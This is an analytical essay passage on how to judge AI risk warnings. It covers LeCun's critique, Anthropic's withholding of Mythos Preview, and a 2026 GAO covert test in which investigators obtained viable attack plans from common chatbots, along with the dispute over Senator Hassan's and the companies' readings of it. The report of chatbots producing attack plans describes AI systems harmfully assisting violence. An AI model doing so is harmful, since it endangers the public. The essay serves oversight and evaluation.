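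LeCun was right that Anthropic could benefit from alarming results. Calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large companies. But his employer, Meta, released open models and had its own interest in playing down the danger. Alarming results can also hurt the company that reports them. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, and plaintiffs are now quoting companies' warnings against them. It is better to judge such warnings by what happened later. Warnings about hacking have been fairly accurate, since AI-assisted attacks rose sharply this autumn. High scores on virology questions, however, have so far been a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory.

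The public argument over GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) shows how much people can overstate a single result. Hassan, who requested the study, said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that, unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". According to Mascaro, Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks.

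Her first claim is fair. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News. Her second claim goes well beyond the evidence, because GAO tested whether skilled investigators could get a plan out of a chatbot, not how many people would try or how many would succeed. GAO was more careful, calling misuse "a growing risk". Its report makes no formal recommendations, so it is a good reason to hold a hearing but doesn't support any particular bill.

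The companies stretched their evidence in the other direction. Besides mentioning their improvements since the spring, they told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security. All of this may be true, but the companies were responding to GAO's test mostly with assurances based on their own testing. GAO's Kevin Walsh acknowledged them but still concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. Hassan's committee could make the dispute much easier to settle by asking GAO to repeat its test on the current products and asking each company to predict the result in advance.
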